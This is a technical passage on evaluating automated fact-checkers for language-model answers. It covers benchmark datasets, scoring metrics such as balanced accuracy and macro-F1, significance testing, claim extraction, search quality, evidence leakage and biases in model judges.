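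Different models make different mistakes even in the same period. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) presents a benchmark of about 1,000 annotated answers from ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2. Wholly invented statements were more common in the Llama answers. Chen and colleagues also suspect that a model has more trouble spotting its own errors, which would put checkers that run on ChatGPT at a disadvantage throughout FactBench. A test set with answers from several models lets researchers look for both effects.

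The subject matter of the claims is just as important. FactBench uses only the general-knowledge parts of FELM and FacTool, so it is a poor test of a checker for scientific references. Chern and colleagues have a separate set of 186 citations from literature reviews by ChatGPT, 153 of them false. The Factcheck-Bench annotators removed questions about procedures, such as how to cook something, because checking single facts can't show whether the steps are in the right order.

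The share of false claims strongly affects precision. About a quarter of the items are false in each of the three smaller datasets. When Wang and colleagues ran FacTool on answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2, it labelled only 6% to 11% of the claims false. That estimate is rough because FacTool makes mistakes, but ordinary answers probably contain a smaller share of false claims than these test sets.

Factcheck-GPT flagged 35 of the 56 false claims in FacTool-QA and 21 of the 177 true ones, so its precision was 35 ÷ (35 + 21), or 63%. If it were equally good at recognising each kind of claim in a set of 1,000, of which 80 were false, it would flag 50 false claims and about 109 true ones, and its precision would fall to 31%. It is sensible for developers to add false claims to a test set to measure recall on them, but they should then recalculate precision for the share of false claims they expect.

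The unit being labelled, such as a sentence or a claim, should match what users will see. Chen and colleagues chose sentences because a program can highlight them in the original answer, while an extracted claim may not correspond to any particular words. Labels on single claims locate errors more exactly, and a program can merge them into sentence labels. Getting claim labels from sentence labels requires new labelling, so claims are the safer choice for a new dataset. The share of false items also depends on the unit. In FacTool-QA, 24% of the claims are false, but 54% of the answers contain at least one false claim.

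Labellers need a definition of "unknown" before they start. The 47 unknown items in Factcheck-Bench are 30 factual claims without enough evidence and 17 items with nothing to check. A checker should report insufficient evidence for the first group and skip the second. Combining the two groups under one label makes it impossible to score either skill.

Published results should also state which items were scored. A checker that labels every item false has a precision equal to the share of false items. Wang and colleagues report 19% for this baseline on Factcheck-Bench, but 159 false claims out of the 631 with a definite label would give 25%, or 23% with the 47 unknown items included. The scored claims apparently differed slightly from those in the published count.

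The claims and labels in a public dataset may also be in newer models' training data, and a checker that searches the web might find the dataset itself. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some labelled claims private and adding new ones regularly. If a checker does much better on old public claims than on new ones of similar difficulty, its score on the public set is probably inflated.

### How much 56 false claims can show

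With 56 false claims, each one changes the recall on false claims by 1.8 percentage points. Factcheck-GPT's 35 correct flags give a recall of p = 35 ÷ 56 = 0.625. If we treat the claims as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary from sample to sample, is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.625 × 0.375 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.065.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to 75%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives 49% to 74%:

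(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

So Factcheck-GPT might miss a quarter of such claims or half of them. If it misses half, it catches no more false claims than a coin toss would, but it flagged only 12% of the true claims, while a coin toss would flag half.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 56 claims come from only 27 answers. Two false claims about the same person may depend on the same search results, so a checker is likely to catch both or miss both. With about two false claims per answer and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the 56 claims would carry as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the simple interval would widen to 48% to 77%. A developer with the full data can avoid assuming a correlation by resampling whole answers instead of single claims and recalculating the recall each time.

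At the same recall, and again ignoring this clustering, the 147 false sentences in FELM-WK would give a margin of about 8 points either way. A margin of 5 points requires about 360 false claims. FacTool-QA, FELM-WK and Factcheck-Bench together have 362 false items, but pooling them mixes sentences with claims and combines different definitions of "false".

Factcheck-Bench has about 1.7 false claims per answer, so a similar new set would need about 210 answers to include 360 false claims. If two annotators each spent 15 to 30 minutes on every answer, the work would take 105 to 210 hours in total. If only 8% of claims were false, as in the precision example, annotators would have to judge about 4,500 claims to find 360 false ones.

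## Scoring a checker against human labels

A developer can score a checker by counting how often its verdicts match the human labels on a set of claims. OpenFactCheck does this with its CheckerEval module. According to Iqbal and colleagues, the module returns a report with accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for true and for false claims, the total time and cost, and a table of the mistakes.

### The same claims for every checker

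Wang and colleagues give every checker the same ready-made claims, because checkers split answers into claims differently and human labels exist only for the claims the annotators saw.

This leaves the claim processor untested, a limit that Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a checker flags 62.5% of the false claims it receives, but its own claim processor loses one false claim in five. If the lost claims are of average difficulty, the checker would catch only about half of all false claims in real use (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%).

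### Four counts and six scores

All the usual scores for true-or-false verdicts come from four counts. Let A be the number of true claims the checker passes, B the number of true claims it flags, C the number of false claims it flags and D the number of false claims it passes.

| Score | For true claims | For false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A ÷ (A + D) | C ÷ (C + B) |
| Recall | A ÷ (A + B) | C ÷ (C + D) |
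| F1 | 2A ÷ (2A + B + D) | 2C ÷ (2C + B + D) |

The other three scores cover both kinds of claim:

- accuracy = (A + C) ÷ (A + B + C + D)
- macro-F1 = (F1 for true claims + F1 for false claims) ÷ 2
- balanced accuracy = (recall on true claims + recall on false claims) ÷ 2

Some papers use other names for these quantities. *EAVer* (2026) reports a "False Support Rate", D ÷ (C + D), which is one minus the recall on false claims. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) discusses Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. It equals the sum of the two recalls minus one, so it ranks checkers in the same order as balanced accuracy.

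### Two checkers on 233 claims

Wang and colleagues published rates rounded to two decimals, but the counts can be recovered from them. FacTool-QA has 177 true claims and 56 false ones. Factcheck-GPT, running on GPT-4, had a recall of 0.63 on false claims, so it flagged 35 of them (0.63 × 56 ≈ 35). Its recall of 0.88 on true claims means it passed either 155 or 156. Only 156 fits its precision of 0.63 on false claims, because wrongly flagging the other 21 true claims gives 35 ÷ (35 + 21) = 0.625, while wrongly flagging 22 would give 35 ÷ (35 + 22) = 0.61. The same method gives 104 true claims passed and 47 false claims flagged for FacTool with GPT-3.5, though 105 true claims passed would also fit the rounded rates.

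| | Factcheck-GPT (GPT-4) | FacTool (GPT-3.5) | Calling everything true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims passed (A) | 156 | 104 | 177 |
| True claims flagged (B) | 21 | 73 | 0 |
| False claims flagged (C) | 35 | 47 | 0 |
| False claims passed (D) | 21 | 9 | 56 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 71% | 50% |

FacTool is less accurate than a program that calls every claim true. That program scores 76% because 76% of the claims are true, but it never catches an error. Wang and colleagues had the same problem in *Factcheck-Bench* when they asked ChatGPT which sentences contained something to check. Answering "yes" every time was 89% accurate and ChatGPT was 81% accurate, but ChatGPT had the higher macro-F1, 0.66 against 0.47.

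The always-true program scores 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing, and Factcheck-GPT's lead over FacTool shrinks from 17 points to 4. The always-true program also scores poorly on macro-F1, but macro-F1 depends on precision, which varies with how common false claims are. If Factcheck-GPT and FacTool kept the same recalls on 1,000 claims of which 80 were false, their macro-F1 scores would drop to about 0.67 and 0.49, while their balanced accuracy wouldn't change.

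The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Collot and colleagues compared two automatic judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 but lower on balanced accuracy.

Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because they want judges that can identify which of several models misbehaves most often. In 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random from the whole range, so many of the judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are usually better than guessing, so the advantage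 of balanced accuracy might be different for them.

### Which user would want which checker

Someone who uses a checker to correct text needs to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Balanced accuracy implicitly weights the two kinds. On FacTool-QA, one missed false claim lowers the score as much as 177 ÷ 56 ≈ 3.2 false alarms (true claims flagged by mistake).

FacTool catches 12 more false claims than Factcheck-GPT but raises 52 more false alarms. It is the better choice for users who consider a missed error more than 52 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. An editor of medical leaflets who checks every flagged claim by hand might well be such a user. With FacTool, the editor would have to check 120 claims instead of 56, but 9 errors would get through instead of 21.

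A program that deletes flagged claims automatically would work better with Factcheck-GPT than with FacTool. It would delete 21 true claims and 35 false ones with Factcheck-GPT, compared with 73 true and 47 false with FacTool.

The break-even point rises when errors are rarer. Among 1,000 claims, 80 of them false, FacTool would catch about 17 more errors than Factcheck-GPT but raise about 270 more false alarms. A missed error would have to be about 16 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using FacTool, so even the medical editor might switch to Factcheck-GPT.

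### Results on three datasets

Wang and colleagues tested four systems in six set-ups. Perplexity used its own model as the verifier, while the other systems used Llama 3 8B (a small open model), GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. FActScore searched Wikipedia, and the other systems searched the web. Each cell gives the F1 for true claims, then the F1 for false claims.

| Checker and model | Factcheck-Bench | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK |
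|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.56 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.37 | 0.60 / 0.32 |
| Always true | 0.88 / 0 | 0.86 / 0 | 0.84 / 0 |
| Always false | 0 / 0.33 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.43 |
| FActScore, Llama 3 8B | 0.80 / 0.42 | 0.74 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.39 |
| FacTool, Llama 3 8B | 0.84 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| FActScore, GPT-3.5 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.39 |
| FacTool, GPT-3.5 | 0.81 / 0.46 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.43 |
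| Factcheck-GPT, GPT-4 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.49 |
| Perplexity | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.35 |

These 2024 results come from models that are now long out of date, so they are a poor guide to how accurate a checker built today would be. They still illustrate how to read such a table.

The trivial baselines do surprisingly well. On true claims, only Factcheck-GPT has a higher F1 than the always-true program, and only on FacTool-QA. On the false claims in FELM-WK, the always-false program beats Perplexity and both versions of FActScore. Balanced accuracy on FELM-WK, calculated from the published recalls, is between 55% and 58% for every checker except Factcheck-GPT, which reaches about 65%. FELM-WK may be difficult partly because its items are sentences taken out of context.

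Wang and colleagues conclude that false claims are harder to identify than true ones, but the evidence is weaker than the F1 scores suggest. F1 is lower for false claims in 17 of the 18 results and tied in the other. Random guessing produces a similar gap, though, because false claims are rarer, which lowers precision on them. Recall isn't affected by this rarity, and it is lower for false claims in 12 of the 18 results. The conclusion does fit the finding in *Factcheck-Bench* that searches fail more often on false claims.

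FacTool, which uses web search, had a higher F1 on false claims than FActScore, which uses Wikipedia, in all six comparisons where both ran on the same model. The gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. Part of it came from FacTool flagging more claims overall, both true and false. With Llama 3 8B, it passed only 31% of the true sentences in FELM-WK. Its balanced accuracy was still higher in five of the six comparisons. The two checkers also use different prompts and queries, so the evidence source may not account for the whole difference.

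### Is it the model or the framework?

Factcheck-GPT's lead over FacTool is hard to interpret for the same reason. Factcheck-GPT used a stronger verifier model, a different search service and a different framework (the prompts and steps around the model). Wang and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to GPT-4.

Xie and colleagues tested four frameworks with the same two models, which makes it possible to separate the effects. The averages of their published F1 scores on FacTool-QA give these macro-F1 scores:

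| Framework | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| SAFE | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| FIRE | 0.73 | 0.79 |

When they use the same model, FacTool and Factcheck-GPT are nearly tied, which supports the view that GPT-4 explained most of the earlier gap. The framework also matters, since replacing FacTool with SAFE adds about 0.09, more than the 0.03 to 0.06 gained by replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o.

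Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Loki*, varied the model and the checker separately. Switching FacTool from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o raised its macro-F1 on FacTool-QA from about 0.63 to 0.67. Their own checker, Loki, reached about 0.73 with GPT-4o and the same search service. On Factcheck-Bench, GPT-4o mostly made FacTool stricter. FacTool's recall on false claims rose from 0.62 to 0.87, but its recall on true claims fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore measure both recalls again.

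Loki gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, and Li, Han and colleagues counted a claim as true if it scored at least 0.8. A higher threshold would flag more false claims, but also more true ones. Two checkers with adjustable thresholds may get different results only because their developers set the thresholds differently, so it helps to compare their recall on false claims when their recall on true claims is the same.

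Xie and colleagues also ran FIRE without search. With GPT-4o, its recall on the false claims in FacTool-QA fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Search made almost no difference on FELM-WK or on BingCheck, another set of labelled model answers. A good score on those two sets is therefore weak evidence that a checker's search works.

### Newer comparisons on the same claims

*MAD-Fact* (2025) presents a checker in which several language-model agents with different roles search, debate and vote on each claim. All the checkers in its comparison ran on GPT-4o-mini. MAD-Fact and SAFE both had an F1 of 0.67 on the false claims in FacTool-QA, but SAFE led by 0.74 to 0.67 on those in Factcheck-Bench. MAD-Fact's clearest gain was on FELM-WK, where it caught 59% of the false items, while SAFE and FIRE each caught 44%.

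In that comparison, as in Xie and colleagues' tests, FELM-WK means 184 longer items, 99 of them true, rather than the 532 sentences in OpenFactCheck. Xie and colleagues list an F1 of 0.84 for a baseline that labels everything true, the same figure as for the 532 sentences. With 99 true items and 85 false ones, the F1 should be 2 × 99 ÷ (2 × 99 + 85) = 0.70. FIRE's 0.77 with GPT-4o is therefore above the correct baseline, although it is below the printed one. Readers can catch such errors by recalculating the baseline from the label counts.

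*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that stores the evidence it finds and reuses it for related claims. With GPT-4o, its macro-F1 on FacTool-QA was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for FIRE and 0.76 for SAFE. On Factcheck-Bench, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.76 for FIRE and 0.74 for SAFE. With GPT-5-mini, MERMAID scored higher, at 0.81 on FacTool-QA and 0.79 on Factcheck-Bench.

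MERMAID's lead may be overstated, for two reasons. Cao and colleagues chose the checker's settings using the same datasets they tested it on, which tends to inflate its scores. They also report a lower score for SAFE on FacTool-QA than the 0.81 calculated from Xie and colleagues' figures for the same model, and MERMAID with GPT-4o does not beat 0.81.

Their results do show how much a weak model can lower a framework's score. On FacTool-QA, MERMAID scored 0.52 with Llama 3.1 8B, which often got stuck repeating searches. The difference between its scores with that model and with GPT-5-mini is three times the gap between the best and worst frameworks in Xie and colleagues' GPT-4o tests.

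### Cost and time

Wang and colleagues recorded what it took to check the 765 claims in FacTool-QA and FELM-WK.

| | FacTool (GPT-3.5) | Factcheck-GPT (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $2.50 | $13.30 |
| Language model | $12.20 | $26.60 |
| Total | $14.70 | $39.90 |
| Time | 0.49 hours | 7.67 hours |
| Cost per claim | 1.9 cents | 5.2 cents |
| Time per claim | 2.3 seconds | 36 seconds |

FacTool was faster largely because it sends many requests at once instead of waiting for each reply. Its search bill was lower because its search service charged $0.001 per search, while Factcheck-GPT's charged $0.015. At those prices, the bills correspond to roughly 2,500 searches for FacTool and 890 for Factcheck-GPT.

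These costs leave out the work of dealing with flagged claims. The published rates imply that FacTool flagged about 345 of the 765 claims and Factcheck-GPT about 170. If a person needs two minutes for each flagged claim, that is 11.5 hours of work with FacTool and under 6 with Factcheck-GPT. Paying for the extra hours could easily make FacTool more expensive overall, even though it costs less to run.

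Speed also varies between set-ups. In Xie and colleagues' tests, FacTool with GPT-4o took 2.9 hours to check 559 claims, or about 19 seconds per claim. Li, Han and colleagues measured an average of 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 47, so a few claims must have taken very long, which matters as much as the average in an interactive tool.

FIRE cut costs by searching only when the model was unsure. With GPT-4o-mini, it checked the 559 claims for $0.34, while FacTool with the same model cost $5.16. On Factcheck-Bench, switching FIRE from GPT-4o-mini to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised the language-model cost from $0.19 to $145.66, but raised the F1 on false claims only from 0.67 to 0.69. Prices have changed since, so a developer should measure the cost again with current models.

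### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

When two checkers judge the same claims, a paired test compares them claim by claim. McNemar's test uses only the claims on which exactly one checker is right, because the others don't help to show which checker is better. If the checkers were equally good, each would be right on about half of these claims. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the checkers were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

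Of the 56 false claims in FacTool-QA, FacTool caught 47 and Factcheck-GPT caught 35. The published rates don't reveal how many errors the two had in common, but they do set limits. If Factcheck-GPT also missed all 9 claims that FacTool missed, FacTool won the other 12 claims outright, and

p = 2 × (1/2)¹² ≈ 0.0005.

If the two checkers never missed the same claim, FacTool alone was right on 21 claims and Factcheck-GPT alone was right on 9, which gives p ≈ 0.04. The difference is significant either way if the claims are independent. But the 56 claims come from only 27 answers, so they may not be independent, and a p-value of 0.04 is too close to 0.05 to rely on.

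A checker's lead must be at least six false claims to be significant at the 0.05 level, however the two checkers' errors overlap. A lead of five gives its lowest p-value, 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06, when the leading checker catches every false claim that the other catches, plus five more. On 56 false claims, a lead of six is about 11 percentage points of recall. In Xie and colleagues' GPT-4o tests, Factcheck-GPT caught about 40 of the false claims and FacTool about 37, a difference that chance could easily produce.

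It is best to test true and false claims separately. Across all 233 claims, Factcheck-GPT was right on 40 more than FacTool, a clearly significant lead, but this total does not show that it was weaker on false claims.

A paired bootstrap can compare two checkers on macro-F1 or balanced accuracy, to which McNemar's test doesn't directly apply. It resamples whole answers thousands of times, scores both checkers on each sample and records the difference. The middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval.

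The published rates allow a rough estimate of the 95% interval for Factcheck-GPT's 4-point lead in balanced accuracy. Even assuming independent claims and the most favourable overlap between the two checkers' errors, the interval runs from about −2 to +10 points. The checkers clearly make different kinds of mistakes, but 233 claims are too few to establish which has the higher balanced accuracy.

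None of these tests accounts for changes from one run to the next. Search results change, and a language model may judge the same claim differently the second time. Cao and colleagues averaged three runs for this reason. *PASS-FC* (2025) reports that accuracy changed by at most 0.5% when its main experiment on the Factcheck-GPT data was repeated after two months. Results for FacTool with GPT-4o varied more. It passed 69% of the true claims in FacTool-QA in Li, Han and colleagues' test and 81% in Xie and colleagues' test, a difference of about 21 claims.

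Exact paired tests require the verdict on every claim, which papers rarely include. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) offers the verdicts, the evidence and the model's replies on request. Developers who use CheckerEval already have a file with one verdict per claim, and publishing it would let others run the tests.

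## Testing claim extraction, search, dates and context

A checker that judges ready-made claims well can still do badly on a whole answer, because it has to extract the claims and find the evidence itself. If the claim processor, the retriever and the verifier each succeed on 90% of the false statements that reach them, the checker catches about 73% of all false statements (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Developers therefore need a separate test for each part.

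### Testing the extracted claims

Researchers usually test extracted claims for coverage, faithfulness and independence from context. Coverage is the share of the answer's checkable content that appears in the claims. A claim is faithful if it must be true whenever the answer is true.

It is hard to tell just by reading a claim whether it can be understood without its original context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes rules on healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a correct statement. To detect such cases, they have a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then search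 for evidence on both versions and judge each one. They count missing context as a serious fault if it changes the verdict.

The paper that introduced Claimify compared it with three other extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four on GPT-4o. DnD, another of the four, splits a sentence and adds context in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Faithful claims | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Verdict changed by added context |
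|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99% | 88% | 89% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89% | 92% | 20% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 97% | 87% | 26% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99% | 56% | 97% | 11.9% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful, but they miss 44% of the checkable details, so the verifier can't flag errors in those details. DnD covers the most details but also turns most opinions and other uncheckable material into claims. The last column, which shows changed verdicts, varies little between extractors. Some of these changes may come from the search itself, because two wordings of a claim can bring up different pages.

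Claimify's lead should be treated with some caution because its developers also designed the test, and GPT-4o both wrote and graded the claims. When the developers checked the grading by hand, they disagreed with GPT-4o on the faithfulness of 5 out of 80 claims. Claimify also drops any sentence whose meaning it can't determine, even if part of the sentence is clear. A checker that does this should list the dropped sentences as unchecked so readers don't assume they passed.

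A developer can do a smaller test by hand. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims from 15 answers. They found one unfaithful claim, 13 that couldn't be understood on their own and three missing claims. Three answers were biographies and 12 came from the FactScore-STEM-Geo dataset, so the result may not hold for answers that mix facts with advice.

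### How extraction changes the verdicts

Splitting a sentence can remove a date or condition that its truth depends on. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the claim processor keeps only the figure, the search may return numbers for other years or for France including its overseas departments, and the verifier may reject the claim. If it keeps the figure, date and exclusion in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua attaches the date and the exclusion to the core statement as separate parts, and the verifier marks which part is wrong. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its estimates of factual precision differed from the human figures by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore, a small practical gain.

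The number of claims matters more. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compares extractors using the same verifier. On multi-sentence passages from biographies written by ChatGPT, macro-F1 was 0.64 with FActScore's extraction prompt, 0.76 with VeriScore's and 0.79 with an extractor trained for the purpose. FActScore's prompt produced about 18 claims per passage, and the other two produced four to six. Some of the extra claims were useless, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". A passage failed if any of its claims failed, so each extra claim gave the verifier another chance to reject a correct passage.

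Checkers miss errors when they extract too few claims. DyDecomp, which decides for itself whether to split a text, produced fewer than two claims per answer on long Copilot answers. It correctly labelled 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. One likely reason is that a search for a whole paragraph is unlikely to return the page that contradicts one detail in it. DyDecomp also used a different verifier, which may explain part of the result.

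The extractor that works best with one verifier may not work best with another. The trained extractor had learned to suit its verifier, and macro-F1 on the same ChatGPT passages fell from 0.79 to 0.63 when the researchers paired it with a different one. Developers should test extraction again whenever they replace the verifier.

### Did the search find the deciding source?

The usual measure of search is Recall@K, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first K results. To calculate it, people must list the relevant documents in advance. On the open web such a list is never complete, so a retriever gets no credit for finding an equally good page that isn't on it.

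Another test is to replace the retrieved evidence with passages chosen by human annotators and see how much the verdicts improve. Usmanova and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across the models they tested. This gain is an estimate of how much accuracy is lost to bad search, and so of how much a developer could gain by improving the retriever without changing the verifier.

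Testers should also run the verifier without evidence. Usmanova and colleagues tested language models on climate claims from social media and found that they did worse with search results than without them. The most accurate system was a small model that had learned to judge claims from their wording alone. A high score on such a dataset may reflect patterns in how people phrase false claims, which wouldn't help a verifier catch a chatbot's fluent errors.

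Filtering search results can help a checker. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026), using only mainstream news improved the checker's macro-F1 by 5.9%, discarding irrelevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

Even when the search succeeds, the verifier may miss the evidence in a long prompt. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models the correct evidence surrounded by text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the prompt's length and the evidence's position. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 70B classified 84% of claims correctly when the evidence came first in a short prompt, but 64% when it came about 70% of the way through a prompt of 8,000 tokens (word fragments). With no evidence, it classified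 62% correctly. Qwen3 32B was much less sensitive to position. Text about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant, so passages on the claim's subject that don't settle the claim might reduce accuracy more.

### Evidence that gives away the verdict

A search can also return an existing fact-check of the same claim. This helps someone who wants the right answer, but it spoils a test because the checker may copy the published verdict without weighing any evidence. Lu and Setiawan (2026) recount in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* that earlier researchers found the evidence in some datasets often came from the same article that had supplied the label. A tester can block fact-checking sites and compare the scores with and without the block, but copies of a verdict may still turn up in ordinary news reports.

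Pages published after a claim can reveal its outcome too. Lu and Setiawan studied AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with web evidence. They gave the model Qwen3 14B either all the available evidence or only pages they could date to before the claim. Accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the earlier pages.

Much of that gap comes from missing evidence. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no page they could date to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read. On the remaining claims the gap was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, the gap was close to zero because nearly all the evidence predated the claims. The size of the problem therefore depends on how a dataset's builders collected the evidence.

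Blocking pages doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In another test, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3 no evidence and replaced the names in the claims with placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, but recall on true claims fell from 42% to 13%. For example, Qwen3 accepted with high confidence the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but rejected it when the name was hidden. Hiding names also removes information that any reader would need. But GPT-2 XL, whose training text dates from before 2018, accepted more true claims with the names hidden, so loss of information alone probably doesn't explain Qwen3's drop.

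Testing on fresh claims avoids most of these problems. Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. Their checker's F1 on supported claims was 0.83 at its most balanced setting, and 0.87 where the professionals all agreed. Such a test is expensive to repeat and its claims soon become old, but it is closer to real use than a test on archived claims.

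### FactArena's test of every stage

FactArena, a system for comparing models at each stage of fact-checking, appeared in January 2026. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, used it on 16 models and 400 complex claims from two Wikipedia-based datasets, HOVER and FEVEROUS. Each model works through three stages:

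1. It splits the claim into smaller claims.
2. It receives the title and snippet of the top Google result for the original claim, and lists the evidence needed to judge it.
3. It writes a justification and gives a verdict of "support" or "refute".

The verdicts can be checked against known answers, but there is no single correct way to split a claim or justify a verdict. A panel of four language models therefore compares the work of two unnamed models and chooses the better work. To compare how the models split a claim, the judges merge both lists of smaller claims into a reference list. To compare justifications, they use relevant text from Wikipedia and consider helpfulness, informativeness, soundness and readability.

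About 13,000 comparisons produced ratings like those of chess players. If models a and b have ratings R_a and R_b, the expected chance that the judges prefer a is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)).

When all the models judged a claim correctly, one of them, o4-mini, reversed its meaning. If the models still got it right, o4-mini rewrote it to be harder. Of the 400 claims, 85 were reversed, and average accuracy on those fell from 100% to 68%. Some drop was likely anyway, because Lin and colleagues had picked claims that every model got right.

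The ranking by overall rating differed from the ranking by accuracy:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Rank by accuracy | Overall rating | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5% | 1 | 1084 | 4 |
| o3 | 65.0% | 2 | 1320 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 64.1% | 4 | 1108 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60.9% | 5 | 920 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 9 (tied) | 1128 | 2 |

By the formula, the judges would prefer o3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro about 80% of the time, although Gemini gave slightly more correct verdicts. Lin and colleagues conclude that accuracy on claims is not enough to measure how well a model checks facts from start to finish.

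The results only partly support that conclusion, though it is reasonable. The overall rating measures which model's work the judges liked better, so a model can rise in the ranking by explaining wrong verdicts well. DeepSeek-R1 came second overall although only 55% of its verdicts were correct. The test also starts from a single human-written claim, so it doesn't show how well a model extracts claims from a chatbot's answer. The second stage hardly tests search, because every model receives the same top result.

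### The trouble with models as judges

Lin and colleagues had five people judge 100 of the comparisons. The four-judge panel's joint vote matched the human choice in 75% of them (95% interval roughly 67% to 83%). One of the judges, o4-mini, matched it in 85% on its own, so adding the other three made the result worse on this sample.

The judges agreed with their own panel's majority about 92% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. The people didn't agree especially well with one another (their agreement score was 0.63), which limits how closely any judge could match them.

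Judges may also favour models from their own families. Without the written guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to rank such models higher, and the guidelines reduced this bias. Lin and colleagues didn't let judges rate their own output, but all four judges were also among the models being compared. The judges helped write the reference list from those models' answers, and o4-mini rewrote the claims that had proved too easy.

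Model judges are still useful for finding examples for people to review. A ranking that depends on them needs regular checks against human choices, preferably with judges from outside the competition. Where a stage has a checkable result, such as a verdict or a missing source, counting errors is safer than asking which output looks better.

### JSFactCheckBench: the same claims in twelve settings

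JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark from October 2026, uses human labels throughout and varies what the verifier reads. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) started with 85 questions based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Eleven models wrote 170 answers, two per question, and a small language model split them into claims. Removing duplicates and unreadable items left 1,913 claims.

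Three professional annotators judged every claim, for about $7.50 per claim. They labelled 929 claims as supported, 250 as refuted and 559 as lacking enough information. The other 175 were opinions, conditional statements and similar items that nobody could verify. Two more people relabelled 50 claims using the same passages, and all the labels matched for 94% of them.

Each label has a reference date, normally the day the evidence was collected. For 46% of the questions, such as whether a company's headset has a certain app, the answer can change over time. The reference date is the day on which the claim has to be true, whereas the cutoff in Lu and Setiawan's test excludes evidence published after someone made the claim.

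The annotators also labelled each claim's importance. For the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", the claim that calling one is free is a main claim because it answers the question, while the claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is a side detail. Only 25% of the claims were main claims, 65% were side details and the rest were irrelevant.

Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from a list of approved sites, including those of government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations. They left out two fact-checking sites to keep those sites' verdicts out of the evidence, but newspapers on the list may still have reported some of them. For each claim, the annotators saw up to ten pages from a Google search and recorded the passage that decided the label.

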